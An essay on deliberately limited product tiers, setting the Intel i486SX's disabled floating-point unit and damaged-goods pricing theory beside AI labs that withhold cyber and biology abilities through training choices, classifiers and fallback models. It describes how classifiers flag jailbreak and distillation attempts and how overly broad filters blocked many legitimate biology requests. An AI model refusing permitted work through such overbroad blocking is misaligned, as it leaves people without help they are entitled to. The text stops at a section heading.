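# Deliberately limited product tiers as a pricing and safety device, from the Intel i486SX to frontier AI models

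## The i486SX and the question it raises for AI models

Intel announced the i486SX, a microprocessor for personal computers, on 22 April 1991. It was the cheap member of the 486 family, and its first versions were full 486 chips with one part switched off. AI laboratories in 2026 do something that looks similar. They sell versions of their strongest models that lack, or will not use, certain dangerous abilities, and they keep fuller versions for vetted customers. Intel limited its chip to make money. The laboratories say they limit their models to prevent misuse, though they also charge for access, and it is not obvious that one limit can serve both purposes well. The chip is the simpler case, and most of the facts about it are now public.

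### What Intel switched off

Computers store fractions and very large or very small numbers in a format called floating point, which records a number's digits along with an exponent that fixes where the point goes, as in 6.02 × 10²³. To add two such numbers, a processor has to line up the points, add the digits, shift the result back into standard form and round it. It can do this with ordinary whole-number instructions, but a floating-point unit (FPU), a block of circuits built for the job, is far faster. Before the 486 came out in 1989, PC owners who wanted an FPU had to buy a separate "math coprocessor" for several hundred dollars. The 486 put the FPU on the same chip as the main processor.

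Few buyers in 1991 had much use for a floating-point unit. Word processors move characters around and databases compare and copy records, and whole-number instructions handle both well. Even the game Doom, which came out two years after the SX, did not use the unit. Low demand also reinforced itself, as Michal Necasek describes in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, an article on the computing-history site OS/2 Museum. Most PCs had no floating-point chip, so no sensible company wrote a word processor that needed one, so most people had no reason to buy one. Spreadsheet and computer-aided design users did buy them, enough that at least four other firms made compatible chips. Farquhar's *486SX vs 486DX* lists AutoCAD, the fractal program Fractint and the ray tracer POV-Ray among the programs that gained a lot.

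The first SX chips still contained the floating-point unit, which a few customers wanted badly and most would not miss. The best account of what Intel did to it comes from a commenter under the OS/2 Museum article, who worked at Intel from 1988 to 1999 and identifies as the product engineer for the first two versions of the SX. By that account, only an identification number and a single bond wire separated the early SX from the full chip, now renamed the 486DX. Bond wires are the hair-thin wires that connect a die, the piece of silicon, to its package, and this one disabled the floating-point unit. Intel did not test the unit in SX chips, so nobody would have known whether a given one worked.

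A participant in an August 1992 Usenet discussion, Shaver's *Does a 487sx shut down the 486sx??*, pointed out that skipping the test saved a little money. But the silicon was the same size, so the early SX cannot have been much cheaper to make than the DX. It was very nearly what economists such as McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, call a damaged good, a version deliberately made worse that costs the seller at least as much as the full version.

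Owners who later needed floating-point arithmetic could buy the 487SX, which Intel sold as a math coprocessor and which went into an empty socket beside the SX. According to OS/2 Museum's *Intel OverDrive Part I*, it was actually a complete replacement processor, indistinguishable to software from a 486DX. It had one more pin than a DX, which carried no signal and only stopped people from putting the chip in the wrong way round. Another pin disconnected the original SX from the wires that lead to memory and the rest of the machine, so the 487SX ran everything while the SX stayed on the board unused.

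Alvarado, Fellers and Davidson, in *Intel 487SX Math Coprocessor*, guess that Intel wanted the disabled SX left in place so that owners would not move it to another computer, which would have cut demand for upgrades. They also note that Intel admitted the 487SX could replace the SX in some machines, but did not guarantee that it would work. The product engineer's comments suggest a more practical reason, at least for the later plastic version of the SX: Intel meant computer makers to solder it directly to the board, which made it hard to remove. The 487SX was not very popular. Most people who had not needed a floating-point unit in 1991 still did not need one in 1992, and by then Intel had a better upgrade for the same socket, the OverDrive, which ran at twice the clock speed.

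### Prices and the competition from AMD

Tredennick (1991), in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report of 29 May, listed prices for three chips that Intel made from essentially the same die: $588 for the 486DX, $258 for the SX and $799 for the 487SX. The SX saved money only for buyers who never upgraded. Those who did paid a total of $1,057, or $469 more than the price of a DX, for roughly the same computing power and were left with an idle chip.

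Intel released the i486SX in April 1991 to compete with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). A month earlier, AMD had released a clone of the 386, Intel's previous generation of processor, and its fastest version ran at 40 MHz, against 33 MHz for Intel's own. The Los Angeles Times' *Vendors Scurry to Offer PCs for New Intel Chip* reported that the SX would sell for about half the price of the existing 486 and for less than the high-end 386. Intel could also have competed by cutting the price of the 486 itself, but that would have given the discount to everyone already paying full price. The product engineer says Intel made the SX to compete for low-end buyers without lowering the price of its flagship.

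IBM's first SX computers cost between $8,345 and $12,695, and the cheapest cost about 25% less than IBM's cheapest full 486 model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Latest IBM PCs Use Intel's New Microprocessor* (1991). That implies a gap of nearly $2,800, more than eight times the difference between Tredennick's two chip prices. Either IBM had also economised on other parts or it was using the new chip to divide its customers into price tiers.

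The SX was no great bargain for its speed. Farquhar reckons that a 40-MHz 386 with an external cache (a small store of fast memory) could outrun an SX at 16 or even 20 MHz and keep up with one at 25. Byte magazine found in June 1991 that a computer with AMD's chip matched or beat SX machines from two other makers and cost a third to a half less, according to passages the forum user rasz_pl reproduced in *486 DX4 75Mhz…. let's talk about it*. AMD's chip also cost less on its own. *Proliferation of 386/486-Compatible Microprocessors to Accelerate in '92* (Slater, 1992) lists January 1992 prices of $180 for AMD's 40-MHz 386, $237 for the SX at 20 MHz and $319 at 25, and $417 for a DX at 25 or 33 MHz. At 25 MHz, a buyer therefore paid $98 more for a chip with its floating-point unit switched on.

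Intel also limited the SX's clock speed. Slater (1992) pointed out in a May editorial that Intel sold the chip only at 16, 20 and 25 MHz, although there was no reason it could not run at 33 or even 50. Plenty of people wanted fast whole-number arithmetic and did not care about floating-point arithmetic. A fast SX would have drawn them away from the DX, on which Intel's margins were much higher. Slater thought Intel could keep the SX slow only as long as no other company made a 486.

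That was about right, and the pressure began even before the rival 486s arrived. Later that month, Microprocessor Report's news column *First Silicon on Intel's P5* reported that Intel would cut the price of the 25-MHz SX by 58%, from $282 to $119. AMD had taken roughly 40% of the 386 market by early 1992. Intel attributed the cut to a new version of the chip that left out the floating-point unit altogether. But the new die was only about 12% smaller, and the newsletter said the real target was clearly AMD, along with Cyrix, another maker of compatible chips.

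By July 1994 the premium for the floating-point unit had shrunk. Gwennap (1994), in *Intel Slashes Prices on Pentium, 486DX2*, lists a 50-MHz 486 at $204 with the unit and $168 without, and expects the two prices to meet in early 1995. Three years after first switching the unit off, Intel had good commercial reasons to stop charging extra for it. Competitors were selling chips without the unit at speeds Intel would rather have kept for its DX line. Intel also wanted the unit in as many machines as possible, so that software companies would start to rely on it and buyers would move up to the Pentium, which had a stronger one.

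### A deliberate limit or a salvaged defect

According to an old story, when the floating-point unit of a DX failed its test, Intel disabled the unit and sold the chip as an SX. People were repeating this on Usenet in 1992, and Molecular Expressions' *Intel 486SX Microprocessor*, on a university site, still presents it as fact and mistakenly states that the SX had no internal cache. If the story were true, the SX would be a much less interesting product, because Intel would have been selling at a discount chips it would otherwise have thrown away.

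Nobody has proved that Intel disabled working floating-point units to make the early i486SX. Early SX and DX dies were the same size, which fits with the unit having been on the SX die, and Andy Glew of Intel wrote in a 1992 Usenet thread that the original SX was the DX with floating point disabled. But die size can't show whether the unit worked, because a broken unit takes up as much space as a working one.

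Other evidence counts against the rumour. Intel shipped the DX in volume from late 1989 but introduced the SX only in mid-1991, so no SX existed when manufacturing faults should have been at their worst. The two chips also carry different identification numbers, model 0 for old DX chips and model 2 for the SX. Necasek found no sign that Intel could change the number after production, which suggests that SX chips were made as SX chips. The product engineer says that yields (the share of usable chips in a batch) were excellent at the time, and that a flaw would rarely ruin the floating-point unit while sparing everything else. If one did, Intel could not have trusted the rest of the chip to last.

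Richard Wells, a commenter on the article, was not persuaded. He recalled Intel presentations from 1990 suggesting that the company would sell partly defective chips with the faulty features disabled. Necasek allowed that Intel might have made most SX chips as such and added some failed DXs to the supply. Someone could test this by reconnecting the floating-point unit in an old SX and checking whether the identification number changes, but none of the commenters reported having tried it. The rumour is unproven, and it is not a good explanation for a chip that Intel meant to sell in volume.

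The dies from 1992 onwards are easier to interpret, provided one knows that Intel was making the SX in two processes, an older one with 1-micron features and a newer one with 0.8-micron features. Removing the floating-point unit shrank the 1-micron die from about 174 to 155 square millimetres and the 0.8-micron die from about 82 to 72 (converted from the newsletter's figures in square mils). A 0.8-micron SX with the unit was therefore little more than half the size of a 1-micron SX without it, so a small die does not by itself show that the unit is gone. Once the unit was gone, the SX was an ordinary cheaper product, since Intel used less silicon to make it and had nothing left to disable.

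### From the chip to AI models

The AI models discussed here are programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Others offer hosted models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers send in requests. An i486SX owner had the whole chip, including the disabled part, whereas the customer of a hosted model never has the model itself, and the developer can change its limits overnight.

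Laboratories usually charge software developers by the million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of a word in English. Tokens a model writes generally cost more than tokens it reads. At $10 per million, a 2,000-token answer costs two cents.

The large laboratories all sell models in tiers, at several prices. Most of the cheaper tiers are smaller models that cost less to run, unlike the early SX, which had a part switched off. A tier resembles the SX when the model has an ability, in computer hacking or biology for example, that the laboratory keeps most customers from using. Laboratories often do this with a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers for prohibited content. When the classifier flags a request, the laboratory can refuse it or use a fallback, a less capable model that gives a weaker answer than the main model would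 have given.

Intel's limit had no safety purpose. Fast decimal arithmetic on an office computer wasn't dangerous, and Intel would sell the missing part to anyone who could pay for it. For an AI tier with a dangerous ability held back, we need to ask both whether the limit lets the laboratory charge different customers different amounts for nearly the same product and whether it keeps dangerous help away from people who would misuse it.

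## Damaged goods: when it pays to sell a worse version

Long before anyone sold AI models, economists had worked out when deliberately limiting a product helps a seller charge customers different prices. In one of their standard examples, IBM released a cheaper version of its laser printer in 1990 that ran at half the speed. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), PC Magazine discovered that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that IBM had added to the cheaper one to slow it down, which made it more expensive to produce.

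*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) explains such products as a form of price discrimination, which means earning different margins from different buyers of the same or nearly the same thing. *Price Discrimination*, Rasmusen's course page built around the article, lists the 486 for class discussion, along with Sony's MiniDisc, educational software and a plastic for dentures.

A damaged good is a worse version made by limiting a unit that the maker could have sold at full price. Most cheap products don't fit that description. A car with a smaller engine costs less to build, so its maker would charge less for it even with no interest in sorting customers. Factory seconds don't fit either. If a chip has a faulty block or fails at the top speed, the maker sells it under another name at a lower price. The maker gives up nothing by doing this, because it could never have sold that chip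 as the full version. But a cheap grade can include both seconds and damaged goods, because if orders exceed the supply of faulty chips, the maker has to fill them with good ones.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a seller has damaged a product. Several consultants told McAfee that FedEx held back its second-day packages so that people who needed speed would not choose the cheaper service in the hope of early delivery. McAfee tested this in March 2006 by sending a next-day and a second-day package from Pasadena to each of four addresses. Tracking records showed that three of the second-day packages sat in a Los Angeles facility for a day and then travelled in one day. FedEx had not held the fourth, which was going two miles, so McAfee concluded that the company did not do this systematically.

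### An invented example

A seller that knew what each customer was willing to pay would not need a second version, because it could sell everyone the full product at different prices. Intel could not tell engineers from office users, so it had to rely on self-selection, in which buyers reveal their type by the version they choose. This puts two constraints on the prices. Each buyer must value the version meant for them at no less than its price, or they will buy nothing. That version's value to them minus its price must also be at least as high as the other version's, or they will choose the other one.

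In a hypothetical market of 100 people, forty are engineers, who value the full chip at $600 and the limited one at $300. The other sixty are office users, who value the full chip at $280 and the limited one at $260. Each chip costs $100 to make.

If the seller offers only the full chip, it can charge $600 and sell to the engineers alone, for a profit of $20,000, or charge $280 and sell to everyone, for $18,000. Suppose it adds the limited chip at $260, the most an office user will pay. An engineer values that chip at $300, so buying it would leave the engineer $40 ahead. The full chip has to leave the engineer at least as well off, so the seller can charge at most $560 for it. At those prices, if indifferent buyers choose the version meant for them, the profit is $28,000. Compared with selling only the full chip at $600, the seller loses $40 on each engineer, or $1,600 in all, and gains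 $160 on each office user, or $9,600 in all.

The table adds a second market with the same values but only 20 engineers and 80 office users.

| Offer | Profit with 40 engineers | Profit with 20 engineers | Each engineer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip at $600 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Full chip at $280 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $320 |
| Full chip at $560, limited chip at $260 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $40 |

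Selling two versions earns the most in both markets, and with these values it does so whenever the market has 7 to 79 engineers. With fewer than 7, the seller earns more by selling everyone the full chip at $280, and with more than 80, by selling only to engineers.

The result depends on which buyers the limit hurts. Suppose the limited chip were worth half as much as the full one to both groups, $300 to engineers and $140 to office users. The seller would have to price it at $140. An engineer who bought it would then gain $160, so the seller could charge no more than $440 for the full chip. With 40 engineers, the total profit would fall to $16,000, below the $20,000 from selling the full chip alone. Profit falls because the limit makes the cheap chip much less attractive to its intended buyers, and the resulting low price forces the seller to charge less for the full chip too.

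### McAfee's condition

McAfee's general version replaces the two groups with a whole range of buyers. Call v the value that a buyer places on the full version and λ(v) the value that the same buyer places on the limited one. λ(v) is zero when v is zero, never falls as v rises, and always rises more slowly than v. Both versions cost c to make. Suppose the seller already offers the full version at p, its most profitable single price. Adding the limited version raises profit if

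λ(p) − c > λ′(p) × (p − c)

where λ′(p) is the slope of λ at p: how much more the limited version is worth to a buyer who values the full version at one dollar more.

To see where this comes from, suppose the seller uses the limited version to reach people who value the full one at up to a dollar less than p. Each new buyer adds about λ(p) − c in profit. To attract them, the seller must price the limited version λ′(p) below what someone who values the full version at p would pay for it. That would tempt existing buyers to switch, so the seller must also cut the full version's price by λ′(p). The seller therefore gains λ(p) − c times the number of new buyers and loses λ′(p) times the number of existing buyers.

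The seller could also have reached the same new buyers with an ordinary one-dollar price cut. It would then have earned p − c on each new buyer and lost a dollar on each old one. Since p is already the best single price, the total gain and total loss must be equal, so the number of old buyers equals the number of new ones times p − c. Substituting this into the comparison and canceling the number of new buyers gives the condition. The number of buyers at each level of value affects the condition only through p.

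Damage that reduces every buyer's value by the same percentage always fails the test. If the limited version is worth a fraction β of the full one, the left side is βp − c and the right side is βp − βc, so the left side can't be larger when β is below one. Damage that reduces every buyer's value by the same dollar amount also fails. In the invented market, a limit that reduced it by $20 would leave the engineers valuing the limited chip at $580. With that chip priced at $260, the seller could charge only $280 for the full one.

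The best limit for the seller takes away nothing that low-value buyers care about, but makes the limited version worth no more to high-value buyers than to anyone else. If the limited chip were worth $280 to engineers and office users alike, the seller could charge $280 for it and $600 for the full one, and earn $30,800. That is as much as it would earn if it knew the most each customer would pay and charged accordingly. McAfee's example is the rule that travellers on a discount air fare must stay away over a Saturday night, which many holidaymakers planned to do anyway and most business travellers hated.

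McAfee also applied the theory to Microsoft's products. The theory fits the Home edition of Windows XP well, because the features that edition lacked were for networked corporate machines and few households would miss them. But McAfee conceded that it was not much help with the standard edition of Office 2003. That edition included PowerPoint, which McAfee thought home users had less use for, and left out Publisher, which they might well have wanted for school brochures.

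### Who gains and who loses

Deneckere and McAfee also showed that damaging a product can be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This happens in the invented market with 40 engineers. Without the limited chip, the seller charges $600 and the office users get nothing. With it, the office users get a chip, though at a price equal to what it is worth to them, and each engineer pays $40 less. If the seller took another $5 off both prices, every buyer would be better off and the profit would still be $27,500.

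The engineers gain from the limited chip even though none of them buys it, because the seller has to lower the price of the full chip to keep them from switching.

With only 20 engineers, selling the damaged chip causes a net loss. The best single price would have been $280, but the engineers now pay $560 for the full chip. Together they lose $5,600, while the seller gains only $4,000. The other $1,600 is the value the seller destroyed by making each of 80 chips worth $20 less. The office users get a worse chip but are no worse off overall, because in either case they pay exactly what the chip is worth to them. With these numbers, the damage harms the engineers when there are fewer than 36 of them, because the seller would otherwise have sold everyone the full chip at the lower price. When there are more than 36, the seller would otherwise have priced the office users out, so the damage harms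 no buyer.

Judging a damaged good requires an estimate of what the seller would have done without it, and for the i486SX that is uncertain. If Intel would otherwise have kept the 486 expensive and left low-end buyers to AMD, the SX probably hurt no one who bought a 486. If Intel would have cut the price of the whole 486 line, DX buyers paid more because it sold the SX instead.

The calculation also assumes that buyers know their own needs, so it omits the extra cost to SX owners who later found they needed floating-point arithmetic. It also omits any resentment at owning a chip with a part switched off, and any harm a buyer might do to others with the full version.

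### The early and the later i486SX

The early i486SX was a damaged good for all practical purposes. It misses the strict definition only because Intel saved the cost of testing the floating-point unit, and that saving cannot explain much of a $330 price gap. A few of the untested units were presumably broken, which would make those chips factory seconds, though nobody would have known which ones they were.

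Disabling the floating-point unit was also close to the best limit Intel could have chosen, because AutoCAD users lost a great deal and people who ran a word processor lost almost nothing. Nobody seems to have measured what either group would have paid, so this argument rests on what the software needed and does not test McAfee's condition.

Intel's cap on the clock speed is harder to explain this way. A slower clock slows every program, which looks like the kind of across-the-board damage that is unprofitable. But McAfee assumes that two buyers who value the full version equally also value the limited version equally, which was not true of the 486 market. An engineer and someone running a very large database might both have paid $588 for a DX. Without a floating-point unit, the chip was of little use to the engineer but nearly as good for the database. Slater argued that the cap on speed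 kept buyers who only wanted a fast chip from settling for an SX.

The later SX had no floating-point unit on the die, so it was not a damaged good. Intel could still use it to price discriminate, because price discrimination depends on margins. In July 1994 the unit added $36 to the price of a 50-MHz chip and, on the 0.8-micron process, took up about 10 square millimetres of silicon. If that silicon cost Intel less than $36, which seems likely, Intel earned a larger margin from buyers who wanted the unit.

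### What competitors do to the premium

This works only if the seller can keep the price of the full version well above its cost. In the invented market, the seller charges $560 for a chip that costs $100 to make. A second maker with the same costs could offer the full chip at $250 and take both groups of customers. As the two undercut each other, the price would fall towards $100. At that point nobody would buy the limited chip, because it also costs $100 to make and does less. McAfee uses this to identify price discrimination. Where the damage saves nothing, sellers in a competitive market would offer only the full version, so a discounted limited version must be there to sort customers.

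The 486 market moved in that direction. In January 1992 Intel charged $98 more for a 25-MHz 486 with a working floating-point unit than for one without. By June Cyrix was charging only $20 more for its 25-MHz processor with a maths coprocessor than for the processor alone (MicroDesign Resources, 1992). Cyrix had to make the coprocessor as a separate chip, whereas Intel only had to leave a working part connected. Cyrix's processor was about 10% slower than Intel's 486 at the same clock speed, so the two were not perfect substitutes.

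When AMD began selling its own 486 in 1993, it offered only the full DX and the faster DX2. According to MicroDesign Resources (1993), it delayed the less profitable SX until it had more production capacity. A new competitor with few chips to sell will naturally start with the versions that have the highest margins, which are the margins the limited version was meant to protect.

Competition at the bottom of the market also hurts the seller, though less directly. Suppose a rival in the invented market sells a basic chip that is useless to engineers but leaves each office user $50 better off. To keep the office users, the seller has to cut the limited chip from $260 to $210. That makes the limited chip more tempting to engineers, so the seller also has to cut the full one from $560 to $510, even though nobody else sells a comparable chip. The profit from two versions falls from $28,000 to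 $23,000. If the rival's chip left office users $80 better off, the limited chip would add nothing to what the seller could earn from the engineers alone. Intel was in roughly this position in 1992, when it slashed the price of the SX and still had a DX to sell.

### Menus for language models

Economists have recently begun to model how AI companies price language models, and several treat the company as a seller with a menu of plans, much like Intel with its two chips. In most of this work the company does not need to damage anything. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026) show that even when users value many tasks differently, a single number can summarise what each user is worth to the seller if the same technology serves all of those tasks. The best plan is then a contract in which the buyer commits to spending a set amount and draws on it to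 buy tokens at the cost of producing them. The menu sorts buyers by how much they use.

Zhong (2025), in *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, goes further and finds that degrading the model for cheaper plans would lose money. Zhong assumes that customers differ in how urgently they need an answer. A reporter on a deadline has no use for an answer that arrives tomorrow, while an analyst with months to spare is happy to let the system run. The seller can separate them with usage caps alone, because the reporter will take a small allowance at a high price per unit and the analyst will take a large one at a lower price. Both want the model to have the best chance of producing an answer at every moment, so a worse model would only reduce what they would pay. Zhong's analysis leaves out companies that sell several models and customers whose tasks differ in value. McAfee's buyers differ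 in that second way, so the two results do not conflict, and whether damaging a product is profitable depends on which difference between customers the seller is trying to detect.

AI companies also sell faster and slower service on the same model, which looks rather like FedEx's two kinds of delivery. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, argue that here the slower service actually costs less to provide. The processors that run a language model handle requests in batches, and a larger batch costs less per request but makes everyone in it wait longer. Running the slow tier on older hardware also saves money. Using figures for two generations of Nvidia processors, they calculate that a seller with a fast tier and a slow one would earn 26% to 66% more than with the best single tier. This applies when hardware costs are a large part of what a request is worth;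 when requests are worth far more than the hardware they use, one fast tier for everybody earns just as much.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) comes closest to the logic of the damaged good. It studies a monopolist that chooses each plan's quality, amount of advertising and price. The middle plans, which carry some ads, are worse than they would be on a menu without advertising. Subscribers to the ad-free plan then have less reason to trade down, so the company can charge them more for an unchanged service. The second constraint in the invented example has the same effect. If engineers had valued the limited chip at $280 instead of $300, the seller could have charged $580 for the full one.

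The middle plans are not strictly damaged goods, because in this model higher quality costs the company more and ads bring in revenue. Some users of the plans with the most ads gain a useful service that the company would not otherwise have given them. If better answers make advertising valuable enough, the company raises every plan to the same top quality with the same full load of ads. The tiers then merge, since nobody pays extra for an identical plan.

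*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) examines what a company gains by keeping its strongest AI model from most customers. Its economic model is based on Anthropic, which in April 2026 sold Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers but gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much stronger at cybersecurity. The company's gain rises with the gap in ability between the two models, which Besanson estimates at 25% to 40% for cybersecurity, and with the share of paying customers shut out, about 95%. Part of this gain has no equivalent in the Intel case, because an AI company may also sell its own applications, and competitors who build theirs on its models have to use the weaker one.

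Besanson finds that these profits last as long as the company withholds the model, because competition among ordinary models does not reduce them. But Besanson assumes that only one company can build the strongest kind of model, which rules out the sort of competition that wore down Intel's premium. A second laboratory that had an equally strong model and a more generous access policy would erode these profits, as AMD eroded Intel's premium on the DX. Besanson also describes only the company's gains, and allows that withholding a model that could do harm may still be good for society.

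Both Ji and colleagues and Besanson measure a model's quality with a single number. That suits a model that is a little worse at everything, but a laboratory that wants to prevent misuse is more likely to hold back one ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Losing that ability would matter much more to a security firm than to a novelist. McAfee's λ describes such a limit better because it lets the loss depend on the buyer, and by McAfee's condition, this kind of limit is profitable.

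## Three ways to make an AI tier weaker

A laboratory can create what people call a limited tier in three ways. It can leave out the training that would build a particular ability, filter requests for that ability after training, or sell a smaller model, which is worse at most things. Only filtering resembles what Intel did with the i486SX in 1991, because the laboratory has a finished product but keeps most customers from using one part of it.

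### Smaller models

A smaller model has fewer weights and needs less arithmetic for each token, so the same processors can serve more customers. This makes it comparable to a car with a smaller engine rather than a damaged good.

OpenAI released what looks like a pair of this kind on 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work, costs $2 and $10 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* that Sol came within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's price per token is a quarter of Astra's, so it probably also used about 20% fewer tokens.

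Outsiders don't know what each model costs to run, so they can't tell whether OpenAI also earns a wider margin on Astra. If it does, OpenAI is price discriminating without damaging a product, as Intel could with the later i486SX.

Both GPT-6.2 models, Sol and Astra, reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to put cyber safeguards on Sol, which costs $2 per million tokens, as well as on Astra, which costs $8. Size did affect another risk, AI self-improvement. Rojas notes that Astra reached OpenAI's High level and Sol fell below it.

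### Leaving an ability out of training

A language model learns first by predicting large amounts of text and then by practising tasks that its developers choose and score. The developers can leave out hacking exercises and keep ordinary programming ones. They can also try to weaken a skill the model has already learned.

Anthropic has tried to limit its models' cyber ability in training. With Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with reducing cyber ability "differentially", meaning by more than the model's other abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company deliberately avoided training that model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8.

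Opus 5 became much better at those tasks anyway. A programmer who can trace an obscure bug through unfamiliar code has most of the skills needed to find a security hole, and the same seems to be true of models. On OSS-Fuzz, an evaluation that Anthropic developed, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time, but it was far worse at writing exploits, the working attacks that use those vulnerabilities.

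Opus 5 kept a good deal of cyber skill even without the cyber training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it at 70% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been OpenAI's leading model for this kind of work.

Anthropic put classifiers on Opus 5 too. These classifiers let customers look for flaws in source code (the code programmers write) but block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic associates more with attackers. They also block exploit writing and penetration testing (trial attacks on a network to find its weak points). Anthropic expected them to trigger about 85% less often than the classifiers on its more capable Fable 5. Opus 5 thus combines selective training with a light filter. Anthropic gives verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions.

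Opus 5's discount is similar to that of the early i486SX. Opus 5 launched at $5 and $25 per million tokens, half the price of Fable 5, while Intel sold the SX for 44% of the DX's price. Opus 5's limits also look like the kind McAfee's theory favours, because people doing ordinary work lose little. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task.

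But Opus 5 is a different model from Fable 5 and is better at some tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. OpenAI also reported that Opus 5 scored 55.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, compared with 48.7% for Fable 5. An SX, by contrast, could not outrun a DX at the same clock speed, because it was a DX with a part disabled. Opus 5 also didn't require customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, as Fable 5 did, so a firm with confidential documents might have preferred it regardless of price.

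A fairer comparison would be with an Opus 5 that had received the cyber training, which would have the same number of weights and cost the same to run. By that comparison, the real Opus 5 would count as a damaged good, because the test considers the cost of each unit and not what the seller spent on design. But Anthropic sells no such model, so Opus 5 is not a damaged version of another product. It has more in common with the later SX, which Intel made without a floating-point unit, although Intel saved silicon on each chip and Anthropic saved only once, in training.

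Opus 4.7 is a little closer to deliberate damage, because Anthropic worked to make the model worse at something instead of skipping some work. But Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger product that Anthropic was keeping from most customers at the time, was also a separate model.

### Filtering the answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had released Mythos Preview in April.

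When a customer asks Fable 5 for something, such as turning a known flaw in a web server into a working attack, classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, jailbreaking attempts, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Fable 5 answers with its full ability unless the classifiers flag the request and stop it from responding. At launch, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic told the customer about the switch.

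Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may still refuse to write the attack. The fallback matters more to customers with harmless requests. If a classifier mistakenly flags a question from someone who only wants to patch the server, that person gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model instead of no answer.

Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, its product page for the current version. One likely reason for the difference is that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, so sending it flagged cyber requests would restore some of the capability the classifiers withhold.

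The switch is automatic in most of Anthropic's own applications. Developers who use the model through its programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves, or their flagged requests are blocked. A user of a third-party product may therefore get no answer where a user of Anthropic's app would get a weaker one.

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. But the share of sessions affected varied widely between customers. Anthropic had chosen to release Fable 5 quickly with filters it knew were too broad, and most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. A novelist might never have triggered the filters, while a biologist would have triggered them all day, at least until August, when Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin,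 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). McAfee's λ, the value each buyer places on the limited version, would have been close to the value of the full version for the novelist and far below it for the biologist.

Anthropic's figures for the current versions show roughly how much performance a scientist loses to the filter. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. For the cybersecurity and protein-design tests, the company lists only the Mythos scores, which don't show how well Fable would perform for a customer.

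Anthropic can also turn off each filter separately. Glasswing members got the model with the cyber filter off. Anthropic planned a version for biologists with the biology and chemistry filter off and the cyber filter on. Intel would have needed a bond wire for each part of the chip it wanted to sell separately.

### How far Fable 5 resembles the i486SX

Anthropic trained one model and put part of its ability behind a filter, much as Intel made one die and disabled a working part of it for most buyers. Fable 5 also probably costs about as much to run as Mythos 5. The classifiers add some cost, as did the chips IBM added to slow down its cheaper printer. Answers from Opus reduce the running cost slightly, if Opus's lower price reflects a lower cost to run. In terms of cost, then, Fable 5 is a damaged good, or as close to one as the early SX was.

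Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched at the same price, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If they also cost the same to run, Anthropic earns the same margin on each, so it isn't price discriminating between them. If anyone could buy either model, nobody who wanted the abilities missing from Fable 5 would choose it, because Mythos 5 costs no more. Fable 5 has those customers only because Anthropic refuses to sell most of them Mythos 5. Intel, in contrast, would sell a 487SX to anyone for $799.

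Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much as either new model. The newer model may have been cheaper to run, but Anthropic would also have found it harder to keep the price of Mythos high once Fable 5 was on sale. While a computer in 1991 ran on one processor or the other, a customer approved for Mythos can send ordinary work to Fable and use Mythos only for the requests that a filter would catch. Any premium would therefore apply only to that small share of the work.

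The limits also work differently. The SX's disconnected bond wire disabled the floating-point unit for every program and left everything else alone. Fable 5 still has its full ability, so Anthropic's classifiers have to sort each request into permitted or forbidden, and they sometimes block permitted work or let forbidden work through. Unlike SX owners, Fable 5 customers can't know on the day of purchase exactly what is missing. They find out one request at a time, and the answer may be different next month.

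The distillation filter has no parallel in the SX. Anthropic justifies it on safety grounds, since a copied model might lack safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic's business, because a competitor with a good copy could undercut the original.

### OpenAI's refusals and its cyber models

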